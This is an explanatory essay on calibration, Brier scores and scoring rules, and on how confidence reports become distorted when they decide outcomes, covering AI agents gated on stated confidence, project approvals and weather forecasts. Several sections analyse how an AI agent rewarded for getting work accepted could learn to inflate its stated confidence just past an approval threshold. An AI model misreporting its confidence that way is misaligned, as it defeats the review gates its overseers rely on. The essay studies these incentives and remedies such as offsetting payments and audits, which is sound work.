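# How probability forecasts are distorted when they trigger decisions, and what this predicts for AI confidence reports

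## Calibration, decision thresholds and AI confidence reports

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 2% chance that a borrower will default within a year. People often use such forecasts to make decisions. For example, a company's board might fund any project that its engineer says has at least an 80% chance of finishing within budget. The same can happen with an AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself until it has finished a task. Its owners might let a change into the product without human review whenever the agent puts the chance that the change works at 80% or more.

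Both rules are gates, which let an action go ahead or send it for review when a reported probability crosses a threshold. Whoever sets a gate needs to know what share of the things rated at 80% by that particular source turn out well.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Suppose that in the years before the board adopted its rule, the engineer rated 100 projects using only three probabilities, and all 100 projects went ahead.

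| Stated chance of finishing within budget | Projects | Finished within budget | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 80% |

The stated and observed figures agree in every row, so the engineer is calibrated. Real records are noisier. With 40 projects that each have an 80% chance, luck alone typically moves the observed frequency by about six points, so a gap of that size is weak evidence of miscalibration.

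Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Half of the 100 projects finished within budget, so a colleague who wrote 50% (the base rate) on every form would be calibrated too, but the forecasts would be useless to the board. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which rainy and sunny days alternate. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on sunny days, another says 50% every day, and both pass the calibration test. The paper also cites a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra showing that a forecasting procedure can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of weather.

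The colleague lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher numbers to cases that turn out one way than to cases that turn out the other. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means none. The engineer gets 0.79 and the colleague 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a forecaster who inflates every number by the same amount keeps the same AUROC.

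### The Brier score

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), from the US Weather Bureau, introduced a score that responds to both qualities. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

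Foster and Hart show that this average is exactly the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated number and the success rate among cases given that number. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases given the same number. A group in which a fraction *f* succeeded contributes *f*(1 − *f*), weighted by its size. For the engineer, the calibration part is zero and the refinement part is 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.178.

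Now add a second engineer, who sorts the projects into the same three groups but writes 35%, 80% and 95% on them.

| Forecaster | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | Projects that pass an 80% gate | Of those, within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated engineer | 0 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 40 | 80% |
| Inflating engineer | 0.036 | 0.178 | 0.214 | 60 | 70% |
| Colleague who always writes 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | none to count |

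The board that relies on the inflating engineer approves 60 projects at an average stated chance of 90%, and 70% of them come in within budget. This engineer still has a better Brier score than the calibrated colleague, because the inflated forecasts still sort the projects by their chance of coming in within budget. By keeping a record of outcomes, the board could learn to read this engineer's "80%" as 50%. Foster and Hart prove that this kind of correction, even when it uses only past outcomes, lowers the Brier score in the long run by the whole calibration part. It can't restore sorting that a forecaster has discarded, for instance by writing 85% on every project.

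Studies of AI models often report expected calibration error (ECE) instead, which is the average unsquared gap between stated and observed figures. The inflating engineer's ECE is 0.18, while the colleague who always says 50% has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE alone is little evidence that the numbers are useful.

Brier said that the score could not be "gamed", as the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.7 chance and considers reporting some number *r*. The expected score is

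0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)²

The second term is zero only at *r* = 0.7. The expected score is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.22 for 0.8, 0.25 for 0.9 and 0.30 for 1.0. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, the average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.0, so the forecaster would do best by claiming certainty.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score is strictly proper, so any departure from the best estimate makes the expected score worse (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013). Honest reporting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if forecasters have nothing else to gain or lose from the report, which is usually not the case when the report triggers a decision.

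### Two forms of AI confidence report

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. That gives two ways to read its confidence in an answer.

One way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a prompt that requests the model's best guess and a probability between 0 and 1 that the guess is correct. The model writes a number, just as the engineer does. Another way is to use the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the model gives the whole answer a probability of 0.72. Long answers tend to look doubtful on this measure because each added token usually lowers the product, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities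 instead, which is about 0.85 here.

Stated confidence and token scores are different measurements, and the token score for a given answer depends on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang held each answer constant, across five open models and four sets of questions, and changed only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The token score's AUROC, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while the AUROC for stated confidence stayed at 0.70. The choice of prompt can therefore determine which of the two looks better. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared them in four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, and found an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 for the token measure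 and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

Gates on AI agents will mostly have to use the confidence the agent states rather than its token probabilities. Many companies do not expose their models' token probabilities, and a program that acts on an agent's output usually receives only the text. Even with access to token probabilities, an agent that has edited a dozen files has not given a single short answer whose probability could be looked up.

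### Stated confidence and private estimate

Stated confidence is the probability a forecaster or AI system reports. The private estimate is the probability it would use for its own decisions. Sometimes one can infer the private estimate by asking when nothing depends on the answer, or by watching other choices. An engineer who writes 80% on the form but turns down an even-money side bet on the project probably doesn't believe the 80%.

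In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether language models have anything that deserves to be called a "private estimate". They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave the model 16 different requests, some asking for a probability, some asking for a decision, and some offering a bet at given odds. They then fitted one hidden number per case and checked whether it predicted responses they had left out of the fit. It ranked those responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much less well for weaker ones. The probabilities that models stated were fairly good measurements of the hidden number, especially in the capable models.

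Other findings seem less favourable to stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activations contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that stated confidence lies along a separate, almost unrelated direction. Adjusting the stated number to match the internal signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Kumaran had models state their confidence and then, in a separate step, choose whether to give a user the answer or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

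These results are compatible if the model acts on roughly the confidence it states and makes little use of a better estimate of correctness inside the network. Under the behavioural definition used here, the error would then be mainly in the private estimate. If the internal signal is counted as what the model "really" believes, the error would be in the report instead. This reconciliation is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks, but the choice of definition matters when judging whether an AI system is honest about its confidence.

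### Gates already in use

In July 2026, the software hosting company GitHub announced a system in which agents that sort incoming bug reports and requests rate their confidence in each change as high, medium or low (GitHub, 2026). *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes the default setting, under which high-confidence changes apply automatically and the rest wait for a person. The system covers labels, assignments and the closing of reports, but not code. GitHub warns that it is a convenience, not a security control, because an agent with the right permissions can make the change directly.

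*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI reviewer can accept a code change automatically only if it reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and finds no warning signs. Most changes also need a low enough score from a separate risk model. The system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into the codebase. The changes it reviewed were later reversed at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Much of that difference probably arises because the system sends riskier changes to humans, and the figures don't isolate what the confidence score contributes.

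In the opening example, unlike at Meta, the agent rates its own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of this in which a solution is accepted automatically if an agent built on the same model gives it a high chance of success, and sent to a human if the estimate is low. The paper warns that this becomes dangerous if the estimates are poorly calibrated.

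A rating of "high" or "8 out of 10" doesn't correspond to a known frequency, so someone has to count how often changes with that rating turn out well before the threshold is meaningful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model releases, so published documentation gives little help, at least for the underlying models.

### Three ways for an 80% to mislead

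If a forecast of 80% is enough for approval but only 60% or 70% of the approved cases succeed, there are three possible explanations. The human and AI cases in the following sections differ in which explanation the evidence supports.

The engineer's private estimate may be wrong, even if the engineer sincerely believes the 80%. More data and better feedback should then improve the estimate, but removing the gate would not change it. One of the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested predicted 73% success on average but succeeded 35% of the time. The agents' errors may be of this kind, since nothing in the experiment depended on the numbers they reported.

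Forecasters may report a probability that differs from their private estimate when they have a stake in the decision, meaning something to gain or lose from it apart from any reward for accuracy. For example, an engineer believes 60% but writes 80% because approval means three years of interesting work. Typical signs are forecasts clustered just above the threshold, or forecasts that move when the threshold moves. Training the engineer to estimate better won't fix this.

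Or the gate may select overestimates. Suppose 100 code changes each have a 70% chance of working, and an honest agent estimates 80% for half of them and 60% for the other half. Its average estimate is correct, but a gate at 80% passes only the 50 changes the agent overestimated, and about 70% of those work. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this selection effect is general. Anyone who chooses options by their estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased.

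Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same effect in AI systems, using test scores instead of stated probabilities. Language models rewrote their own instructions, and a rewrite was kept if it scored better than the current version on a small test set. With 16 test items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 fresh items. With 256 test items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Noise in the scores and the rule for keeping rewrites were enough to produce this excess, even though no one had a reason to exaggerate.

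Selection effects and poor private estimates are not sharply distinct. An agent that knew how noisy its estimates were would pull all of them toward 70%, and then nothing would pass the gate by luck. A perfectly calibrated forecaster is immune to the selection effect, because by definition 80% of the cases it rates at 80% work out. The distinction is still useful because averaging over all cases will show whether a forecaster is generally too optimistic, but it won't reveal the problem with the agent in this example.

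But that average is often unavailable. The table of 100 projects exists only because all 100 went ahead. Once the board applies its rule, the projects rated at 20% and 50% don't go ahead, and nobody finds out how many would have finished within budget.

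## Why accuracy rewards fail when the forecast decides something

Suppose the board starts paying its engineer an accuracy bonus of η × (1 − Brier score) for each project, where η (eta) sets the size of the bonus. Assume for now that the board always learns whether a project would have finished within budget, even if the project was never funded. An engineer who cares only about the bonus does best by reporting honestly, but one who also wants the project approved often does better by exaggerating.

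### The threshold inequality

If the private estimate is *q* and the engineer reports *q* + *d*, the expected Brier score rises by *d*², as in the earlier arithmetic, so the exaggeration costs η*d*² in expected bonus. That cost is tiny for small exaggerations: with η = 1, one percentage point costs 0.0001 and ten points cost 0.01. The benefit of crossing the gate, *b*, is the same however small the step that crosses it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, state the resulting condition. Exaggeration pays whenever

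*b* > η*d*²

Take η = 1, a gate at 0.80 and an engineer to whom approval is worth 0.2, a fifth of the largest possible bonus.

| Private estimate | Exaggeration needed | Expected bonus lost | Net gain from reporting 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | +0.1975 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 | +0.16 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | +0.04 |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | −0.0025 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.16 |

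The break-even point is 0.80 − √0.2, or about 0.35. Anyone whose private estimate falls between 0.35 and the gate at 0.80 gains by reporting exactly 0.80, since a higher number would increase the accuracy penalty with no further benefit. The board would therefore see reports below 0.35, a cluster at 0.80, and honest reports above 0.80, but none between 0.35 and 0.80.

If the private estimates are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, 20% of projects would pass the gate under honest reporting. With this incentive, 65% pass, and only about 58% of the projects rated at exactly 0.80 finish within budget.

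The stake can also be negative. An engineer who would lose 0.2 from approval, perhaps because the project means two years on a remote site, never reports 0.80 or higher, because reporting 0.79 gives up only 0.044 of the accuracy reward even when the engineer is certain of success.

A larger accuracy bonus narrows the range of estimates that the engineer exaggerates, but no finite bonus eliminates it. The range has width √(*b*/η), so the board has to quadruple the bonus to halve the range. Narrowing it to five percentage points requires a bonus of η = 80, at which point a perfect forecast earns 400 times what approval is worth.

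The board could instead raise the gate. If approval is worth *b* = 0.01 to engineers, they exaggerate by up to ten percentage points, so a gate at 0.90 passes exactly the projects with private estimates of 0.80 or more. The board then makes the right decisions even though the reports are false. But the board has to know *b* to set the gate, and this approach fails when *b* is large. With *b* = 0.2, even a gate at 1.00 passes every project with a private estimate above 0.55.

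### Rejected options have no outcome to score

In practice the board never sees how rejected projects would have gone, so suppose it pays the bonus only on funded ones. Suppose also that the engineer has no stake in the projects. An engineer who believes a project has a 50% chance of success gets nothing for saying so, because the board rejects the project, but can expect a bonus of 0.66 by claiming 80%. Now suppose the board instead deducts the Brier score from the engineer's salary, again only for funded projects. An engineer who believes 90% expects to lose 0.09 by saying so, but loses nothing by reporting 79%, because the board then rejects the project. The bonus and the deduction differ only by a constant, which would be irrelevant if the board scored every forecast. When it scores only funded projects, the constant determines whether the engineer exaggerates or understates.

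The board can get the right projects funded by adding a constant to the reward. Suppose it pays 0.16 minus the Brier score on funded projects and nothing on rejected ones. An honest forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, so the engineer breaks even at the gate. An engineer who believes 70% but claims 80% expects to lose 0.06, while one who believes 90% and reports it expects to gain 0.07. But every report below the gate earns zero, so the engineer has no reason to distinguish a 10% project from a 70% one.

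The difficulty is worse when the board needs believable forecasts for several options. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Experts take turns revising a public forecast of each option's chance of profit, and the company pays each expert according to how much their revision improves the forecast's accuracy. The company will choose the option with the higher forecast and cancel payments for forecasts about the other. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is 1/3.

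If the expert reports honestly, wind looks better and the company invests in it. The expert's report did not improve the wind forecast, so the company pays the expert nothing. The expert can instead report the true estimate for solar and claim that wind has no chance. The company then invests in solar, the expert earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and no outcome tests the claim about wind. The company gets the option the expert considers worse, even though the expert has no interest in the choice itself. Chen and colleagues credit the idea behind the example to Othman and Sandholm (2010).

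Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, discuss a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that leads officials to impose restrictions, which prevent the cases. In the extreme case, no single number would turn out right. Separate forecasts for each policy avoid this problem, because "many cases without restrictions" and "few cases with them" can both be correct. But officials adopt only one policy, so the forecast for the other is never checked. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts in such settings, even when each policy gets its own forecast.

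### Sometimes choosing at random

The known remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market of this kind must do so for an honest report to always be uniquely best. If two experts disagree only about an option that the company will certainly not choose, any given report earns them both the same expected score. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both.

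If every option has some chance of being chosen, the company can restore honest incentives by dividing each score by the probability of the choice it made. A forecast for an option with a 5% chance earns 20 times the usual score when that option is chosen, so its expected contribution is the same as if the company always tested the option. Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one exam question per student. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be marked and the less likely ones carry proportionally more weight. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters don't need to know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that no option is ruled out.

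The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes act against the forecasts. In the table of 100 projects, 60 had ratings below 80%. Funding a random 5% of those means about three extra projects, two of which will probably overrun. That may be acceptable for information about budgets, but it would be hard to defend for surgery or the release of a dangerous product. Smaller probabilities make bad choices rarer, but they also make payments vary more. At 1%, an engineer who forecasts 70% for a project that overruns loses 49 instead of 0.49. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) lists this variance and the large worst-case losses as reasons to look for an alternative.

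One proposal is to score forecasts against a proxy, such as a separate signal that the decision maker holds about each option. For example, the board might ask the engineer to predict what an independent surveyor has concluded. The board can score that prediction whether or not it funds the project, so it can always fund the best one. This works only if the proxy is informative about the outcome and the people involved don't collude.

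Lending provides another exception. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a rule that always lends to the borrowers judged least likely to default. When people supply the information, they don't know for certain who will get a loan, and this uncertainty can replace deliberate randomisation.

Sometimes the operator can learn the outcome of a rejected option with extra work, and random audits are then enough. In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, the operator checks a random sample of all candidates, including those it didn't select, and divides the scores by the audit probability. For example, a software owner could test a rejected code change without adding it to the product. The variance problem remains, because the variance grows in inverse proportion to the audit rate.

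None of this removes the engineer's stake in the decision. If the board funds 5% of low-rated projects at random, reporting 0.80 still raises the chance of approval from 5% to 100%. In the worked example, that increase is worth 0.19 to the engineer instead of 0.2, and the break-even estimate rises from 0.35 to 0.36.

### Paying to offset a known stake

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers forecasters who have a stake in the decision their forecast informs. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold, in which case the town will rent a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the ceremony moves there. An ordinary scoring rule would leave the forecaster with a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

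Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. For the engineer, the board deducts 0.2 from the bonus each time it approves a project. If the engineer privately estimates 60% but claims 80%, the deduction cancels the 0.2 gain from approval, and the expected accuracy score falls by 0.04. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for a forecaster with a known stake has this form. The forecaster doesn't need to know the threshold, as long as the decision maker promises to make the deduction for whatever decision follows. Hiding the threshold without making the deduction weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

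The scheme can be expensive because a forecaster who expects to get their preferred decision anyway may decline to take part. Persuading them can require a payment as large as the difference between what the best and worst decisions are worth to them. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose interests in the decision are small or already aligned with the decision maker's, or who must forecast as part of their job.

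A larger problem is that the board must know how much approval is worth to each engineer. Suppose it deducts 0.2 from every engineer who gets approval. An engineer who values approval at 0.3 still gains 0.1 from it, and so exaggerates any estimate above 0.48. An engineer who values it at 0.1 now loses 0.1 from it, and so reports less than 0.80 even when certain of success.

### Cowgill's impossibility theorem

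Changing the payment rule can't avoid this. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, considers any scheme that asks only for a probability and uses it to set both the chance of approval and the payment. The payment can also depend on the outcome, which everyone eventually observes whether or not the project goes ahead. Suppose the forecaster could have at least two different stakes, and could hold any belief with either one. Then honest reporting is always optimal only if every report gives the same chance of approval, so a scheme that guarantees honesty can reward accuracy but can't use the forecast to make the decision.

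Suppose a simple gate is set at 0.80, and some engineers' private estimates are just below it and others' just above. To keep them all honest, the expected payment has to fall by exactly the value of approval as the report crosses the gate. No single payment rule can do this for engineers who value approval differently, because one drop can't equal both 0.1 and 0.3, or even both 0.20 and 0.21.

One might hope to escape by replacing the gate with a chance of approval that rises gradually. Cowgill's proof covers that case too. Write *x*(*p*) for the chance of approval after a report of *p*, and *w*₁(*p*) and *w*₀(*p*) for the payments after success and failure. An honest forecaster with stake θ (theta) expects

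*U*(*p*) = θ*x*(*p*) + *p* *w*₁(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *w*₀(*p*)

If honesty is optimal, a small change in the report doesn't affect the expected payoff to first order. So when the true belief rises slightly, the expected payoff changes only because success has become more likely. It changes at the rate *w*₁(*p*) − *w*₀(*p*), which doesn't depend on θ. The gap between the expected payoffs of two honest forecasters with different stakes is therefore the same at every belief. That gap equals the difference between their stakes multiplied by *x*(*p*), so *x*(*p*) must also be the same at every belief.

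The theorem holds however close together the two stakes are. It also holds when every outcome is observed, so audits and random choices don't avoid it.

### Asking about the stake, or accepting small lies

The theorem does not rule out schemes that ask forecasters about their stake in the decision as well as their belief. In Cowgill's main example, a firm is deciding whether to expand a factory. Expansion earns the firm 1 if demand is high and loses it 1 if demand is low. The division manager privately values expansion at some θ between 0 and 1 and privately estimates the chance of high demand as *p*. The firm asks for both numbers and expands if they add up to at least 1. If it expands and demand turns out low, the manager pays 1.

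Expansion is worth θ to the manager and carries an expected charge of 1 − *p*, so the manager's expected net gain is θ + *p* − 1. The firm expands exactly when this is positive, so the manager has no reason to lie about either number. The firm learns only whether θ + *p* exceeds 1, because all reports that lead to the same decision have the same consequences.

The decision depends on how much the manager wants expansion. A manager with θ = 0.9 gets it with only a 20% chance of high demand, and the firm then expects to lose 0.6 on the factory and collect 0.8 in charges. This dependence is unavoidable because, as Cowgill shows, no finite payments can implement a rule in which the required stake jumps at some belief. A fixed gate at 80% for everyone is such a rule. Engineers just above the gate would all claim whichever stake brought the best payment, so the board would again have a single payment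 for everyone. Asking about stakes therefore doesn't make a fixed gate workable. The board has to let engineers who want approval more through on weaker evidence and charge them for failures, which is a poor arrangement when the failures hurt other people.

Some smoother rules also require extra payments, which Cowgill calls implementation rent, to keep reports honest. The firm may do better with a slightly worse decision rule that is cheaper to run. In a version of the factory example where optimistic managers also tend to have larger stakes, this switch raises the firm's payoff by about 7%.

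The theorem concerns exact honesty, but a board might accept approximate honesty. If it knows the stake to within 0.01 and deducts its best guess, the threshold inequality limits exaggeration to √0.01, or ten percentage points, when η = 1. Boutilier proves a general bound: the largest misreport grows with the square root of the uncertainty about the stake. The resulting harm is limited because only misreports that cross the gate affect the decision. Suppose the board gains 1 from a project that finishes within budget and loses 4 from one that overruns, so that it breaks even at 80%. It loses 0.25 on average by approving a 75% project and 2.2 by approving a 36% project. Boutilier also suggests a score that penalises errors most heavily near the gate, where they can affect the decision.

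This seems the most practical solution for a board that can estimate stakes reasonably well. It helps much less when the stakes are large and vary unpredictably between forecasters.

### What the theory assumes about the forecaster

These models assume a forecaster who knows what the decision is worth and chooses the report with the highest expected payoff. People often don't fit that description. An engineer who wants a project may come to sincerely believe the 80%. The stake has then distorted the private estimate, and a deduction at the time of reporting comes too late. Others dislike lying and will write 60% even though 80% pays better. Most people also care about risk, so a 5% chance of a twentyfold bonus may not motivate them as much as the models assume. Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume that only the current round counts, which leaves out anyone protecting a reputation.

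The meaning of "payoff" is uncertain for a trained AI model. A bonus can affect a model's reports if training rewarded it for similar behaviour, or if the prompt describes the payoffs and the model responds to them, as some models did in tests by Zhou and colleagues. The inequality can matter even if the model doesn't know its stake. If developers reward an agent both for accuracy and for getting its work accepted, reporting 0.80 on a 0.60 case earns more reward than reporting 0.60, and training will tend to reinforce the inflated report. A model that learned this might produce reports that cluster at the acceptance threshold without ever calculating the payoffs.

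AI developers have an advantage over the board because they write the training reward. They can know exactly how much of it depends on acceptance and subtract that part, as Boutilier proposes. They can't so easily measure other tendencies that training may have produced, such as a general bias towards finishing tasks. If those tendencies act like a stake that varies from case to case, Cowgill's theorem applies to them too. Models also may not maximise anything exactly. Zhou and colleagues show that, once the operator has offset the stake, an agent whose expected payoff is within δ of the best possible can misstate its estimate by at most √(δ/η) under the Brier score. With η = 1, a shortfall of 0.01 still allows an error of ten percentage points in either direction.

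## Weather forecasts, where one kind of error costs more than the other

A rain forecaster has an easier position than the board's engineer because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, every forecast gets an outcome, and the forecaster usually doesn't care whether people carry umbrellas. But the forecaster may face an asymmetric loss, in which one kind of error has worse consequences than the other. People tend to complain if they get soaked after a forecast of 5%, but they mostly forget about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. A forecaster who wants to avoid complaints might therefore overstate the chance of rain, a habit usually called wet bias.

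### How much exaggeration the penalty rewards

Suppose the forecaster reports a probability *r* and suffers a penalty of *a*(1 − *r*)² if it rains and *br*² if it stays dry. When *a* and *b* are equal, this is the Brier score multiplied by a constant. For a private estimate *p*, the expected penalty is

*ap*(1 − *r*)² + *b*(1 − *p*)*r*²

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which requires *ap*(1 − *r*) = *b*(1 − *p*)*r*. Solving for *r* gives the best report:

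*r* = *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*))

In odds form, the formula multiplies the private odds of rain by *a*/*b*. Suppose unexpected rain hurts the forecaster four times as much as unexpected sunshine. A private 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which become 4 to 19, or about 17%. A private 60% becomes about 86%. The exaggeration is greatest in the middle of the scale, where a private 33% becomes 67%, and shrinks towards zero at both ends. If wet bias comes from this kind of penalty, forecasts of 40% to 80% should be much too high.

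An asymmetric scoring rule can still be proper, meaning it doesn't reward false reports. *Evaluating Probabilities* develops a family of such rules and applies one to rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

People who use forecasts also often have more to lose from one kind of error than the other, but the forecaster doesn't help them by building that difference into the number. Someone who minds a soaking four times as much as carrying an umbrella needlessly should take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. If the forecaster has already multiplied the odds of rain by four, that person will carry an umbrella when the real chance is only 6%, because both of them have allowed for the same difference.

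### Testing the formula on The Weather Channel

In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts for 42 US locations with rain records from nearby weather stations. The Weather Channel, a commercial US broadcaster, posted the forecasts on its website between November 2004 and January 2006. Each forecast gave the chance of rain between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. on either the same day or one of the next nine days.

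The low same-day forecasts greatly overstated the chance of rain. The channel forecast a 20% chance 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions. The formula produces that gap only if *a*/*b* is about 4.3. The table shows how often it should have rained after higher forecasts if the same ratio applied.

| Same-day forecast | Rain frequency predicted with *a*/*b* = 4.3 | Observed rain frequency |
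|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5% (fitted) | 5.5% |
| 40% | 13% | between 36% and 44% |
| 60% | 26% | between 55% and 65% |
| 80% | 48% | between 76% and 84% |

The observed ranges are the bands Bickel and Kim used to judge whether a forecast was calibrated. Every forecast from 40% to 90% fell inside its band, so the formula fails where it predicts the largest errors, and no single value of *a*/*b* makes it fit the data.

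A different asymmetric loss would fit better, one in which people complain only when it rains after a forecast they had read as "dry". Forecasts should then bunch at the lowest number that doesn't sound dry, with few just below it, like the engineer's reports around the gate. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts look somewhat like this, with 4,316 at 0%, 2,469 at 10%, and 4,930 at 20%.

Bickel and Kim suggest another explanation, based on what a meteorologist and software designer at the channel told them. The channel's forecasters changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of editing the probabilities directly. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying weather variables that would fit the new description. The program treated any probability up to 29% as a dry forecast, so it may have handled those probabilities as nearly equivalent.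 This would distort the low probabilities but not the higher ones, even if the forecasters had no wish to exaggerate.

From April to September, the average same-day forecast was 8.6 percentage points too high, against 2.9 points in the cooler months, and the summer forecasts overstated the chance of rain at every level up to 40%. This seasonal difference is consistent with either explanation. People may complain more about rain in summer because they have more outdoor plans, but summer is also when forecasters have most reason to type "isolated thunder". A direct test would be to let forecasters enter probabilities themselves and check whether the bias disappeared.

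### A comparison with the National Weather Service

If public complaints cause wet bias, government forecasters should show it too. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) covers 12.8 million forecasts for 734 US weather stations, collected between November 2008 and October 2010. They came from the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and a smaller company, CustomWeather. For both studies, the table gives the average forecast, followed by how often it rained.

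| Provider and period | Days ahead | October–March: forecast / rain | April–September: forecast / rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, 2004–06 | 0 | 21.0% / 18.1% | 26.2% / 17.6% |
| | 1 | 22.9% / 21.5% | 26.2% / 19.8% |
| | 3 | 23.7% / 21.6% | 24.8% / 20.3% |
| | 8 | 24.3% / 21.7% | 29.6% / 20.5% |
| The Weather Channel, 2008–10 | 1 | 24.8% / 21.6% | 22.5% / 21.8% |
| | 3 | 19.6% / 21.6% | 19.2% / 21.8% |
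| | 8 | 23.9% / 21.6% | 24.9% / 22.1% |
| National Weather Service, 2008–10 | 1 | 20.1% / 21.8% | 18.9% / 22.0% |
| | 3 | 16.8% / 21.8% | 15.8% / 21.9% |
| CustomWeather, 2008–10 (24-hour forecasts) | 1 | 27.6% / 30.7% | 26.0% / 32.4% |
| | 3 | 29.9% / 30.7% | 30.7% / 32.4% |

The National Weather Service understated the chance of rain in both seasons. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the service's website left out forecasts of 0% and most forecasts of 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%. But its next-day summer forecasts between 40% and 80% were also slightly too low, which the blanks can't explain. Bickel and colleagues attribute this partly to rounding, since a stated 40% seemed to mean anything from 40% to 50%.

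The Weather Channel's higher forecasts also understated the chance of rain. When the forecast was 70%, it rained 84% of the time, more often than after a next-day forecast of 80%. If the forecaster had feared unexpected rain four times as much as unexpected sunshine, it would have rained after only 37% of the 70% forecasts.

The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed people would read it as "we don't know". Bickel and colleagues point out that 50% is a strong statement, because it is more than twice the usual frequency of rain. This practice moved stated forecasts both up and down from private estimates, but it came from a worry about how the number sounds.

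The worst forecasts were among those for more than six days ahead, which the channel's forecasters seldom edited. In the first study, the computer's eight-day forecasts gave a 60% chance of rain on almost a quarter of occasions and a 50% chance on fewer than one in a hundred. Nine days ahead, it rained no more than 32% of the time at any forecast probability, however high. Eight- and nine-day forecasts had worse Brier scores than forecasting the average frequency of rain every day.

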